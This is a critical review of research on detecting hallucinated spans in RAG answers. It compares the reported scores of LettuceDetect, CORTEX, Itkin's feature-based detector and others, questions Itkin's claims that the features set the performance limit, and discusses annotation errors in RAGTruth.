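LettuceDetect is well ahead of Itkin's detector on the one measure they share. Itkin's 0.840 can't be used to rank the two, because AUROC and span F1 can't be converted into each other. The 0.840 also isn't comparable with CORTEX's scores of 0.924 and above, because it comes from question answering, the easiest task for Itkin's detector. The hardest was news summaries, at 0.760. CORTEX is still ahead on question answering alone, although it splits words into smaller tokens.

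Itkin lists the 0.840 alongside the scores of ReDeEP (0.733) and the proxy-analyzer detector (0.836), but those two detectors judge whole answers, which is a different problem from finding the wrong words. For whole examples, Itkin reports an AUROC of 0.795, below the proxy analyzer's.

Yamada and Arase's detector is newer than LettuceDetect but has a lower F1 on both tasks. On question answering, its recall is higher (83% against 62%) but its precision is lower (41% against 67%). Someone who can check every flag might prefer it. It also points to the matching words in the source, which makes checking faster.

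### Do the features set the limit?

Itkin argues that better networks won't help because the 33 features limit what any network can achieve. As evidence, Itkin reports that seven different designs, trained for longer, all reached an AUROC of 0.843 to 0.845, but the detailed results show that only five did. The other two reached 0.833 and 0.827.

The lower of these, a Transformer, scored about 0.80 with all six training methods tried in one experiment, which the paper calls a limit of the design. In another experiment, longer training raised its score to 0.827. Several methods can therefore plateau at the same score either because they share a weakness in how they were trained or because the features contain no more information.

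Adding new features is a better test. When Itkin also gave the same network measurements of how strongly another model, Qwen3-14B, attends to the source at each word, the AUROC on the open models' answers rose from 0.819 to 0.866. The attention features alone reached 0.838. The original 33 features had therefore left out useful information, which supports the claim for these small networks. Those features give "opened" and "closed" much the same numbers if both occur in the passage, and no later step can recover the difference. This limit does not apply to a detector like LettuceDetect, which processes the text directly.

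CORTEX, by Furumai and colleagues, gets better results from other features, which it takes from a model's internal representations. It runs each answer through an open model twice, with and without the retrieved text, and subtracts one set of representations from the other. A supported token's representation should change more when the text is present. With Qwen3-8B, a classifier using only these differences had an AUROC of 0.907 on question answering. Correcting for information that reaches a token through earlier parts of the answer raised this to 0.916, and smoothing the labels raised it to 0.937.

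These results also conflict with Itkin's conclusion that internal representations hold little information about unsupported words. Itkin's best AUROC was 0.637, using representations from the models that wrote the answers. In the CORTEX experiments, an older method that trains a classifier on a separate model's representations reached 0.88 to 0.89 on question answering. The training data and models differ, so the cause of the gap isn't clear, but Itkin's experiment alone isn't enough to support the general conclusion.

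Faulty labels could limit the scores of all these detectors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a revision of RAGTruth's annotations that changes 1,546 cases and adds 3,540 spans across them. In 676 of those cases, the original annotators had marked nothing. According to one source, an illness had affected 100 people (95 passengers and five crew members), but a model wrote that it had affected 100 passengers and five crew. The original labels do not mark this error, so a detector that flags it loses points.

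Itkin's paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who promises to release the code on publication. Itkin claims to be the first to model how neighbouring tokens depend on each other when locating unsupported text, but Ogasa and Arase had published a sequence labeller for the same dataset more than a year earlier. The advantage of sequence labelling over scoring words separately is the best-supported result, since it held in all ten training runs and the smoothing step in CORTEX produced a separate gain.
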